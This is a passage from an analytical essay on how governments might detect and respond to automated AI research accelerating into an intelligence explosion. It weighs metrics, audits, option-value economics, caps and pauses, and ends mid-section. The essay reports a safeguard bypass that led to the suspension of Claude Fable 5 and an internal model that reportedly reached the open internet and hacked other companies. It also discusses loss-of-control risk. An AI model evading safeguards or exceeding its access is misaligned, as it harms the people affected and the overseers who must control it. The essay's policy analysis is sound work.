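Some figures that sound decisive may do little to show whether the dangerous state has begun. A company might automate nearly all its research and still progress at the old pace because one human task, such as setting the research direction, holds up everything else. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that automating this last task could greatly accelerate progress yet barely change the metrics. The automated share would then be almost the same just before and just after the dangerous state began, so its likelihood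 ratio would be close to 1. Headcount could mislead in a similar way, because staff may become more valuable as AI improves, and a company could keep hiring researchers until shortly before it no longer needed them.

Over 90% of Anthropic's research is already at the level where AI "collaborates" or above, so a further rise in that share would be weak evidence. Sarma and colleagues report that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. News that one did would be far more informative because it would suggest that the last bottleneck was disappearing. Data on how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments might show the change earlier, but Sarma and colleagues find no systematic reporting of it.

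Another of the 14 metrics, the annual fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, tracks the pace of progress. It cannot show whether AI caused the improvement, because better data or larger training runs can have the same effect. A government deciding whether to impose a cap would need evidence both that progress had sped up and that AI was responsible.

Collecting a metric does not settle how to respond to it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed values of its published metrics that would trigger limits. The paper proposes a test with consequences set in advance. Independent auditors would select a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they could not, the research and any release that depended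 on it would stop until they fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything.

Such an audit would be bound to affect a decision, but it measures whether staff understand their work, not whether progress is accelerating. A team could understand every step of a programme that was doubling its pace each year. Bodkin and colleagues also quote a researcher who doubted that any red line would be enough on its own, because the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the risk of an intelligence explosion.

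### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes the most developed case for cheap early steps as a general strategy. It argues from four premises that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well if they later need to.

The essay assumes a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that causes a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution, will arrive within ten years. Winter and Bullock do not defend this premise, but their strategy does not require a high probability. On the ladder, reporting that supplied a good test would be worthwhile even at a probability of 1%.

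They also assume profound uncertainty about what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring and how society should respond. This uncertainty makes information valuable, but only if measurement can reduce it. Winter and Bullock are more doubtful about prediction. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

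The argument also assumes that a technology with major military uses will inevitably need some government oversight, since otherwise there would be no government decision for the information to improve. Some writers would rely mainly on private regulators. Winter and Bullock reply that the leading proposals for doing so still require a competent public office to license or supervise those regulators.

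Finally, they argue that this capacity takes years to build, because governments have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to share information and create flexible legal powers. Governments that start only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

Winter and Bullock use these premises to derive a programme that includes reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection and much better funding for government expertise. They expect the burden on companies to be small. They estimate that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

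They make a much stronger claim about public money, that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit because even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. This does not follow, because the size of the effect matters as well as the size of the stakes. At a 6% probability of danger, the expected loss under no action is 60. A programme with a 5% chance of preventing all of that loss would be worth 3, and one with a 5% chance of preventing a hundredth of it would be worth 0.03.

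The practical recommendation still holds because actual budgets are small compared with the value of the information. If *L* were $1 trillion, perfect information would be worth $32 billion on the ladder. In 2026, the American think tank IFP recommended that Congress give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal body for evaluating AI. That is about 0.3% of the $32 billion.

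Winter and Bullock consider the objection that a government with new regulatory tools will look for reasons to use them. They respond that elected bodies can supervise regulators, and that the powers they recommend are not easily abused. This reply is incomplete, because elsewhere they warn that regulation is "stickier" than people expect and hard to reverse. A reporting duty could also be hard to remove, or could grow into a licensing system.

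How much this risk matters depends on which stricter rule the early step might lead to. In the worked example, about a 50% chance that the new powers lead the government to impose a cap after a negative result would cancel the value of the test. For a pause, an 8.5% chance would be enough. This favours a law that creates reporting duties without also making a pause easy to impose.

That safeguard has its own drawback. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because a government might use them to entrench itself or punish opponents. But without the power to impose a cap or a pause, the test loses most of its value. A legislature could pass the necessary law after a positive result, if it had time.

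A test result may arrive too late to be useful. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that rapid automated progress could prevent governments from recognising threats until they had missed the chance to respond. Many of the metrics that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose are lagging indicators, which measure automation after it has happened. If the cap and the pause averted only half as much harm by the time a result arrived, while auditors remained as effective, even a positive result would no longer justify the cap, and the test would be worth 1.9 instead of 13.7. Waiting may still have value when it keeps choices open, which economists call quasi-option value, but those choices must still be available when the evidence arrives.

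IFP proposes preparing for this with "if-then" commitments, in which a company or government agrees in advance what it will do if a measurement crosses a threshold. These commitments would also help with the opposite worry, that officials will pass a modest measure such as a reporting law, point to it as proof that they have dealt with the problem, and do nothing more. Stopping at reporting would be a small mistake at a probability of 6%, when its expected total is 58, compared with 53 for auditors. It would be a large mistake after a positive result, when its expected total would be 322, compared with 192 for the cap.

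### Companies that expect consequences

Under if-then commitments, companies also know which numbers to avoid. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation "for fear of government intervention". A company might not have to lie to do this, because it could define tasks differently, classify research computing as product development or stop running an evaluation likely to produce an alarming score.

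Companies may now have more reason to publish strong results on research benchmarks than to hide them, because such results attract customers and staff. A law that used the same results to trigger a cap would reverse this incentive. Reported automation might then level off just after the law took effect, even though nothing had changed in the laboratories.

The damage from selective reporting depends on whether the government notices it. Suppose that selective reporting reduces the test's sensitivity from 80% to 30% and leaves its false-positive rate at 10%. If the government knew this, it would keep auditors after a negative result, and the test would still be worth 2.4. If it continued to trust the reports, it would take no action after a negative result, and its expected total would be 54.6, worse than the 53 it could have had by ignoring the reports and using auditors. A government that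 trusted the reports would do worse than with no test whenever the true sensitivity was below about 35%.

This shows that a reporting duty can do harm if officials treat the absence of alarming reports as reassurance. That possibility is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that the decision-maker interprets each result correctly.

A government could keep its exact trigger values secret to make the reports harder to manipulate, but it would then lose much of the benefit of committing in advance, and companies could not plan for the restrictions. The government could instead favour records that companies already keep for other purposes. For example, companies track research spending for budgets and taxes, so a false figure given to an AI regulator might conflict with their accounts.

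Public disclosure would let more outsiders look for such conflicts. IFP favours disclosing most measures of automation, but wants companies to do so voluntarily and would limit legal mandates to matters such as risk management and incidents. This approach reduces the risk of heavy regulation, but lets companies withhold the figures most likely to justify a restriction. Existing laws leave large gaps even for incidents. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

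Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that independent third parties corroborate companies' figures. On the ladder, a check that raised the test's sensitivity from 30% back to 80% would be worth 11.3, more than twice the cost of embedded auditors. At a 6% probability of danger, auditors who could achieve that improvement would be worth having just to keep companies' reports honest.

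## Irreversibility on both sides

A test result helps a government only if it arrives while the government can still act on it. Some decisions rule out later ones. A company that deletes a dangerous model may be unable to prove that no copies remain, and a government can lift a restriction but cannot make customers return from a foreign rival. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1970s, and people who want early restrictions on AI and people who want legislators to wait both appeal to ideas from this work.

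### Quasi-option value

Suppose a government is considering a dam that would flood a canyon. It can wait and still build the dam next year, but once it builds the dam, it cannot get the canyon back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a planner who expects to learn more about the canyon's value should be more reluctant to build than one who does not, even if both have the same estimates today. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect".

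Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open because information will arrive before the choice must be made. The OECD explains that this value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If any of these is missing, an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits is enough.

A two-period example shows how to calculate it. A government must decide whether to let a company scale up its automated research, and there is a 10% chance that doing so is dangerous. The payoffs are invented and separate from those of the illustrative ladder. Allowing the scale-up now yields 60 if safe and −400 if dangerous. Holding for one period reduces the safe gain to 50, because the benefits come later, but reveals whether the scale-up is dangerous.

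| Choice | If safe | If dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Allow now | 60 | −400 | 14 |
| Hold, learn nothing, then allow | 50 | −400 | 5 |
| Hold, learn the truth, then decide | 50 | 0 | 45 |

A government that had to choose once and for all would allow the scale-up, since its expected value is 14 and the alternative is worth zero. If the government can hold and learn before deciding, it should hold, because the expected value rises to 45. Holding without learning would be worth only 5, so the quasi-option value is 45 − 5 = 40, all of which comes from avoiding a 10% chance of losing 400.

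Because the government can learn more during a temporary hold, the hold is also better than allowing the scale-up at any probability of danger above 2.4%, whereas a government that could learn nothing by waiting should refuse the scale-up only if the probability exceeds 13%.

Finance has a closely related concept, the real option, the right but not the obligation to invest later. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) gives the example of a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100 with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now has an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, so the firm should wait even though building now is profitable.

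Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) examines how quasi-option value relates to Dixit and Pindyck's option value. For the same decision, quasi-option value is the gain from holding and learning over holding without learning, which is 40 in the AI case. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the gain from holding over acting now, which is 45 − 14 = 31. Only the second figure shows whether to hold. If a hold reduced the safe gain to 10 instead of 50, the quasi-option value would still be positive, at 9, but allowing the scale-up now would be better, at 14. A positive quasi-option value therefore does not show that a government should wait.

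### Whether a hold teaches anything

Arrow and Fisher's result assumes that the information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". This assumption may be wrong for AI. If the only way to discover whether larger systems can sustain their own acceleration is to build them, a hold delays the benefits without producing any information. The hold is then worth 5, and the government should allow the scale-up.

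With the same payoffs, the hold is better than allowing the scale-up if it has more than a 22.5% chance of revealing the truth. An imperfect test can also be enough, as the earlier test with 80% sensitivity would make the hold worth 32.5.

A government can also allow part of the scale-up. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, notes that some conclusions about option value change when there are many possible levels of development instead of all or nothing. Suppose that only scaling reveals whether it is safe, and that the government allows a tenth of the scale-up now and the rest next period if that proves safe. If the gains and losses shrink in proportion, this plan is worth about 42, nearly as much as a hold would be worth if waiting alone revealed the answer. If even a tenth of the scale-up is enough to start an explosion, the plan is worth only about 6, less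 than allowing everything now.

This makes a cap on scale-up more attractive than a pause if danger grows gradually with scale, but not if it appears suddenly at some unknown point. Some of the relevant questions can be answered without larger systems. For example, researchers could use existing models during a hold to measure which research tasks resist automation.

### Losses from waiting

The argument for holding also assumes that most of the gain will still be available afterwards. But a hold might permanently lose the gain, perhaps because a rival captures the market or a temporary rule is never lifted. If the chance of this is *q*, the hold is worth 45(1 − *q*), and allowing the scale-up now is better when *q* exceeds about 69%.

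That figure gives the hold a wide margin, but it depends on the other numbers. If the chance of danger is 4% instead of 10%, a 13% chance of forfeiting the gain is enough to make the hold a mistake. The break-even chance also falls, to about 36%, if a rival would both take the gain and cause the same harm in the dangerous state. The hold would then give up the gain without preventing the harm.

Environmental economists faced the same two-sided problem with pollution. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents, because some equipment, such as a fishing fleet, has only one use. In the 1990s, Charles Kolstad studied how to regulate accumulating pollution when controlling it requires spending that nobody can recover. Irreversible pollution favours stricter control now, while irreversible spending favours waiting. Kolstad found that the irreversibility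 of pollution matters only if a government might later learn something that makes it want to remove pollution already released. By the same reasoning, the inability to untrain a model is a reason for restraint only to the extent that a government might later want the model gone.

Pindyck applied real options theory to the timing of environmental policy and found that sunk costs can favour delay even when damage is permanent. Adopting a policy commits society to the whole cost of compliance, whereas waiting another month adds only one month's pollution. This case for delay is weaker for AI, because a month could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion. Sunk costs still favour measures that a government can introduce in steps, because each step commits society to less.

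### Two appeals to option value

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses option value to argue for early action. Barnett wants governments to keep one plan available, even if they do not think it justified today. Under this plan, governments would prohibit training runs above a compute limit, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that undermined the limit and verify one another's compliance.

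Barnett lists 15 developments that would make this plan harder and rates how reversible each one is. Five are "almost impossible" to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the training of a catastrophically dangerous model. Six, such as the spread of untracked chips, are difficult to reverse. The other four, including the political influence of AI companies, are reversible.

Much of the concern is that a government that could have prevented a model's training by monitoring a few large data centres might be unable to prevent its use once it is trained. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, fit into about a terabyte, and nobody has a reliable way to verify that a developer has deleted every copy.

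Algorithmic progress weakens the plan even if no such model exists yet. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years at the low end and fewer than 30 at the high end. Monitoring large data centres would still work if training took 11,000 chips, but would be almost useless if it took 30.

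Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, developing ways to monitor chip use, requiring companies to report on their AI capabilities, and starting diplomacy with rivals. Barnett expects these steps to cost relatively little today, which is plausible for reporting. The chip measures could be more of a burden, since discouraging direct sales to small buyers and requiring location checks on every new AI chip would affect many firms outside frontier AI. None of the measures would stop algorithmic progress, so they would keep options open only for a limited and unknown time.

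Barnett concedes that there are no clear points of no return and concludes that governments should act early. But a point of no return that governments cannot identify is a reason to act now only if it has probably not passed already. Governments also cannot infer from it how much the time gained by acting early is worth.

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an American Enterprise Institute essay, uses the same theory to reach the opposite conclusion. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a real option, because they can legislate now or wait until they understand the problem better. Passing a law gives up some of that flexibility, a loss that is easy to overlook. He adds that AI is still governed in the meantime, by more than 500 existing federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to it, and by powers over consumer protection and product recalls. He accepts that the regulator's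 option creates uncertainty for companies using AI.

The option to legislate later is valuable only while a government can still use it, and Rinehart says little about developments that could make a later law ineffective. He tells people worried about existential risk that detection matters more than prevention, but detection is much less useful to a government that cannot impose a cap or a pause.

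Barnett and Rinehart disagree mainly about what is hard to undo. Barnett thinks it is AI development, while Rinehart thinks it is the law. Both could be right about different laws. A state rule on software that screens job applicants can probably wait, because courts can compensate people whom the software treats unfairly in the meantime. They could not do the same after an intelligence explosion that went badly wrong. Rinehart's emphasis on detection also supports one of Barnett's recommendations, which is to gather evidence early.

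### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government took two of Anthropic's models offline, then let them return less than three weeks later. The order concerned users bypassing a model's safeguards, not AI self-acceleration, but it is useful evidence of how completely a government can undo a sudden restriction.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June and gave no specific details of the national security concern. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter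 required a licence, "until further notice", before any foreign national could have access, and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

The order affected more people than its wording covered. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone, including Americans. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic says that much weaker models could produce the same exploit. That suggests a false alarm, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that it was one, and the letter gave no evidence to weigh against Anthropic's account.

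The government lifted the restriction in two stages. On 26 June it allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to access Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove writes that this effectively restored the situation that existed before the order.

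When Fable 5 came back, Mythos 5 was still available only to the approved American organisations, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that access for the EU remained unclear. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments may be worthwhile, but they prolong the effects of a temporary restriction.

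The legal position also changed. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions its legal basis, because a user who prompts the model never sees its weights or source code and so may not have received any controlled technology. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar argument. Withdrawing the order did not settle whether the government has this power. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, developers must expect that officials could suspend their main products with little warning.

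The effect on foreign customers is harder to measure. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, calls European fears of an American "kill switch" overblown but says they were still influencing policy in October. European officials had asked for guaranteed access to American models and received none, and Reiners thinks cheaper Chinese models may become irresistible. Europe's push for technological independence predates the order, since the European Commission had published its plan on 3 June, nine days earlier (Fortune, 2026). Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found businesses still choosing American suppliers, although one of its examples, a partnership between the French company Thales and Google Cloud, dates from May, before the order.

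The suspension also shows that the learning that justifies a hold can happen without one. Anthropic and the government spent more than two weeks examining the Amazon report, but they could have done most of this work with Fable 5 still online. The suspension's only benefit was therefore the harm it prevented during those weeks, which was probably small if weaker models could do the same things. A hold has more option value when the activity would do lasting damage before the investigation finished.

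### How reversible each rung is

The thresholds on the illustrative ladder assume that society bears the full cost of a measure even if the danger turns out not to be real. A government that can lift the measure early may avoid part of that cost. Suppose the truth emerges a quarter of the way through, and that starting late would avert no extra harm if the danger is real.

| Step | Full cost borne in both states | Half the cost sunk at the start | Cost stops when the measure ends |
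|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Auditors to cap on scale-up | 10% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Cap to pause | 53% | 42% | 22% |

Reversibility can therefore matter as much as the size of the harm. If a cap is easy to lift, a government can justify imposing it with weaker evidence, as long as the cap will end when the evidence changes.

**Mandatory reporting** is easy to reverse commercially, because companies can stop filing. It may be harder to reverse legally, because regulation tends to persist, as Winter and Bullock warn. The main irreversible risk is that published details teach rivals how to speed up their own research. Failing to collect data is also partly irreversible. If nobody records how quickly AI research moved before automation, officials may later have no baseline for comparison.

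**Embedded auditors** create a more serious version of the same disclosure risk because they see things that companies would never publish. They keep that knowledge even after the government withdraws them. Confidentiality rules and limits on working for competitors would reduce this risk but not eliminate it. Commercially, the arrangement is easy to end because it does not interrupt research or cut off customers.

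A cap on scale-up is harder to undo than it looks. An agency can raise the limit in a day, but a developer that has cancelled a data centre needs years to replace it. Developers could also keep improving their algorithms under a limit on compute. When the cap ended, they would combine those improvements with the extra hardware, and progress might jump instead of resuming at its previous pace. Capping capability directly would avoid this jump, but only if officials could measure capability reliably.

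A **pause** is the hardest response to recover from. The Fable 5 order suggests that a government can end even a badly prepared suspension within weeks and that most of the service can return almost at once. It is much weaker evidence about a research pause, because it restricted access to finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. Customers could also use an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, while they waited. During a research pause of a year or more, staff would leave, and smaller companies might run out of money.

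How far a pause sets a company back against its rivals depends on whether the acceleration is real. If progress continues at today's pace, a company that pauses for six months ends up roughly six months behind. If progress has become ten times as fast, the same pause leaves it behind by as much progress as would take five years at today's pace. A company that pauses is therefore most likely to lose its lead permanently when the acceleration is real, which is also when a pause is most needed. Without acceleration, the company can catch up more easily, unless customers have settled permanently on a competitor's products.

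A pause that rivals also observed would avoid most of this harm, but they would have to accept inspections that they now resist. Barnett considers this resistance reversible, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites. If resistance weakens as the danger becomes clearer, a government that waits may have a better chance of securing a joint pause, but algorithmic progress in the meantime would make that pause harder to enforce.

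## Economic models of slowing AI while learning

A hold that lasts one period and ends with a clear answer is the simplest case. In practice, a government would have to decide how fast AI may advance over months or years, while evidence about the danger arrives gradually. Several economists and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have modelled this problem. They disagree about whether to slow down early or late, mostly because they assume different things about where the danger comes from and how extra time would help.

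### Adopting a technology as fears recede

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how quickly an economy should switch to a new technology that might prove disastrous. Any sector can adopt the technology, and it improves faster than the old one. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen. If one does, the technology does more harm than good wherever firms are using it, and the harm is greater the more capable it has become. Only some sectors can then switch back to the old technology.

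The passage of time provides the evidence. If a disaster is coming, it could strike at any moment, so each quiet year makes it less likely that there is one. Let μ be the probability that a disaster will ever come and λ the rate at which it would arrive. While nothing happens,

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the paper's numerical example, the probability μ starts at 20%, and a disaster, if there is one, takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Twenty years without a disaster reduce μ to about 8%, and forty reduce it to about 3%.

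A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster, so the least harmful sectors should go first. In the paper's example, half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the annual harm ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, the paper's formula implies that no sector should adopt the new one for about 18 years. About 3% of sectors should have switched by year 20, 29% by year 30 and all of them shortly after year 40. Economists call this path convex because adoption starts slowly and then accelerates.

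Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. If it improves by 3.8% a year, the first sectors should switch sooner, in about year 9, but only 14% should have switched by year 30, and full adoption takes almost 60 years. One reason for the slower spread is that a more capable technology does more harm in a disaster. The other is that when benefits grow quickly, most of their value lies in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses little of it.

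Unregulated firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. They might also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems. A government that lacks the information to set such taxes can still improve on no regulation by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

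The model fits an intelligence explosion poorly. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so the government can restrict its use but not its development. An explosion could begin inside a company before any customer had access to the system. Years without a disaster are also reassuring only if a disaster could have happened during them. If AI becomes dangerous only above a certain capability, safe experience with weaker systems reveals little about stronger ones. Even if a disaster could have happened in those years, learning in the example would be far too slow. Over the 17 months of Chan and colleagues' projected explosion, a 20% probability of disaster would fall only to about 19%.

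Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk, and leave both possibilities to later work. They also assume that society is indifferent to risk. A society that disliked risk would probably want to adopt more slowly.

### A speed limit for a company that undervalues harm

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that is either good or bad, where more of it increases the benefit or the harm. The model allows for learning which it is by scaling up as well as by waiting. Scaling up is irreversible, while waiting postpones any benefits.

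In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company controls the pace of AI development. It knows at least as much as the government and gives less weight to harm, relative to gains, than society does. The government can tax, subsidise or forbid any path of development, but it does not know what else the company has learned or how far the company's interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case result across everything the company might know and want. Economists also apply this kind of reasoning to monetary policy.

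In this model, the best rule is an adaptive speed limit. The government works out how far it would scale up in each period if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own evidence. That level becomes the company's maximum. The company can go slower, and it pays no tax as long as it stays within the limit. As the government learns more, it adjusts the limit for the next period.

By their Theorem 1, no other rule guarantees a better result than the speed limit. The company might know nothing that the government does not, in which case no rule can do better than direct government control. The speed limit always does at least as well as direct control, because the company can depart from the government's path only by going slower. A company that undervalues harm will do so only when its private information is bad enough that society would also want it to slow down.

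In the earlier example, a scale-up is worth 60 if safe and −400 if dangerous, so society would want it to go ahead only if the probability of danger is below 13%. Suppose the government puts that probability at 10% and can learn nothing by waiting, so its limit allows the scale-up. The company would bear only 100 of the 400 loss, so it would go ahead at any probability below 37.5%. If the company estimates the probability at 50% from its private tests, it holds back, and society is better off. If it estimates 20%, it goes ahead when it should not, but a government that had not seen the tests would have made the same mistake.

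Theorem 2 concerns whether the government will keep to its rule. A company that expects the rule to change might speed up or stop early to influence the next one. A rule is time-consistent if the government never reaches a point where switching to another would be at least as good in every case and better in some. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst-case result. Other rules can match that result by combining the same limit with payments to the company for approaching it. The government would later want to remove these payments, because the company would be more likely to stop early without them.

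This is useful for AI policy because a speed limit does not depend on a promise that a later government would want to break. But the theorems do not show where to set the limit, which Koh and Sanguanmoo leave to democratic deliberation. The theorems also assume that there is only one company and that the government can measure scale and enforce the limit perfectly. Perfect measurement is a demanding assumption, as the difficulty of defining a cap by pretraining loss shows. If a company were more cautious than society, perhaps because it feared lawsuits, a speed limit could not make it go faster.

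The theorems also do not determine the choice between a cap and a pause, because a pause is a cap that permits zero growth in a given period.

### Buying time for safety research

Waiting can also give researchers time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold in that case, but they do not estimate how much time is needed. Gan (2026) works this out for one scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

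The calculation depends on a distinction that Bostrom drew in 2014. **State hazard** is the danger of having a system of a given capability in operation, and it builds up with every month that passes. **Step hazard** is the danger of advancing to a more capable system, and it depends on how far capability rises rather than how long the rise takes. In Gan's model,

monthly hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

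where *h* is the state hazard, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both.

Suppose a system has a state hazard of 0.5% a month and moving to the next generation has a step hazard of 3%. The total hazard is about 6% if the move takes six months and about 9% if it takes twelve. Slowing down therefore reduces the danger only if safety research in the extra six months cuts the 9% total by more than a third. During a pause there is no step hazard, but the state hazard continues.

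Gan considers a government that promises to keep the monthly hazard of a catastrophe, defined as humans permanently losing control of AI, below a ceiling. The government also promises to meet a deadline that ensures each level of capability arrives early enough to prevent a rival from taking the lead. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

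In the scenario, a company at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost all cognitive tasks. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so development can last at most 30 months. Without any safety research, the final system's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it about 5.8 times. With all the company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months. The research therefore takes at least 17.2 months, calculated from unrounded figures, which is within the limit. If safety research were only half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and no policy could meet both the hazard ceiling and the 30-month limit.

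That minimum leaves no computing power for development, so Gan also constructs a policy that a company could follow. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months, so it can then repeat the original 18-month development path using an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest still goes to safety.

| Lowest productivity of safety research that the government cannot rule out, relative to the scenario | Can it keep both promises? | Customer services lost over five years |
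|---|---|---:|
| Below 0.57 | No | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, with a year of safety research first | 13% |
| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 4.1% |

At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The cost falls on customers, who receive no service for 30 months. The cheapest policy, shown in the last row, also leaves an 8% risk. Better evidence about safety research could therefore cut the cost by about two-thirds, which is a reason to measure the productivity of that research early, as well as the pace of automation.

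None of these figures is estimated from data. Five of the inputs, including the 18 months, the 75% risk and the year a rival would need, are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan chose others, such as the growth of computing power, for illustration. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was much lower, at 5% to 10%. If full speed carried a 10% risk and the ceiling stayed the same, researchers would need only about 2.1 halvings, which would take about six months.

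The ceiling is also looser than it sounds. It allows about a 4.8% chance of catastrophe in a month, and a company that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would run a 77% cumulative risk. The 8% result is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period. Officials would have to measure that hazard to enforce the ceiling. They would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is difficult because the two can overlap.

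### The cost of delay to people now alive

Gan measures the harm from delay as lost services, but people could also die because of it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The operation might kill the patient but could also give them many healthy years, while refusing it leaves them with a small daily risk of death that adds up. About 170,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced AI might cure most of the diseases that kill them.

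In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone. Launching immediately gives a longer life expectancy than never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the assumed gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

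A government can also wait for the technology to become safer. Waiting increases life expectancy as long as safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe fast enough to offset the deaths that occur in the meantime. If people have an average of 40 years left to live and the death rate is constant, 2.5% of them die each year. At that rate, if launching now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces that risk to about 18% or less.

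A constant rate exaggerates the harm of a short delay, because most people now alive are not close to death. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, reducing the risk from 20% to 19.4% would justify a one-year delay. The constant rate is more reasonable for delays of several decades, during which the people now alive would grow old.

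Bostrom finds that the best policy is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress at a moderate rate until a fully capable system exists. Researchers could then test the actual system, and progress would be very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year. By then they would have made the easiest improvements, and the harms of further waiting would outweigh its benefits. In some cases, it is worth speeding up earlier development to reach this productive period sooner.

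A late pause is not always best. If the risk is already low, launching immediately is usually better, while a very high risk that barely falls could justify never launching. When researchers can test the system, one that keeps passing should launch sooner than one that keeps failing.

These conclusions rest only on the interests of people now alive. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future generations also count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. Interests also conflict among people now alive, since someone old or seriously ill has more to gain from an early launch than someone young and healthy, who can wait longer. Bostrom does not present the analysis as policy advice, and warns that a pause could move research into the military or become permanent by default.

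### A rival that reacts

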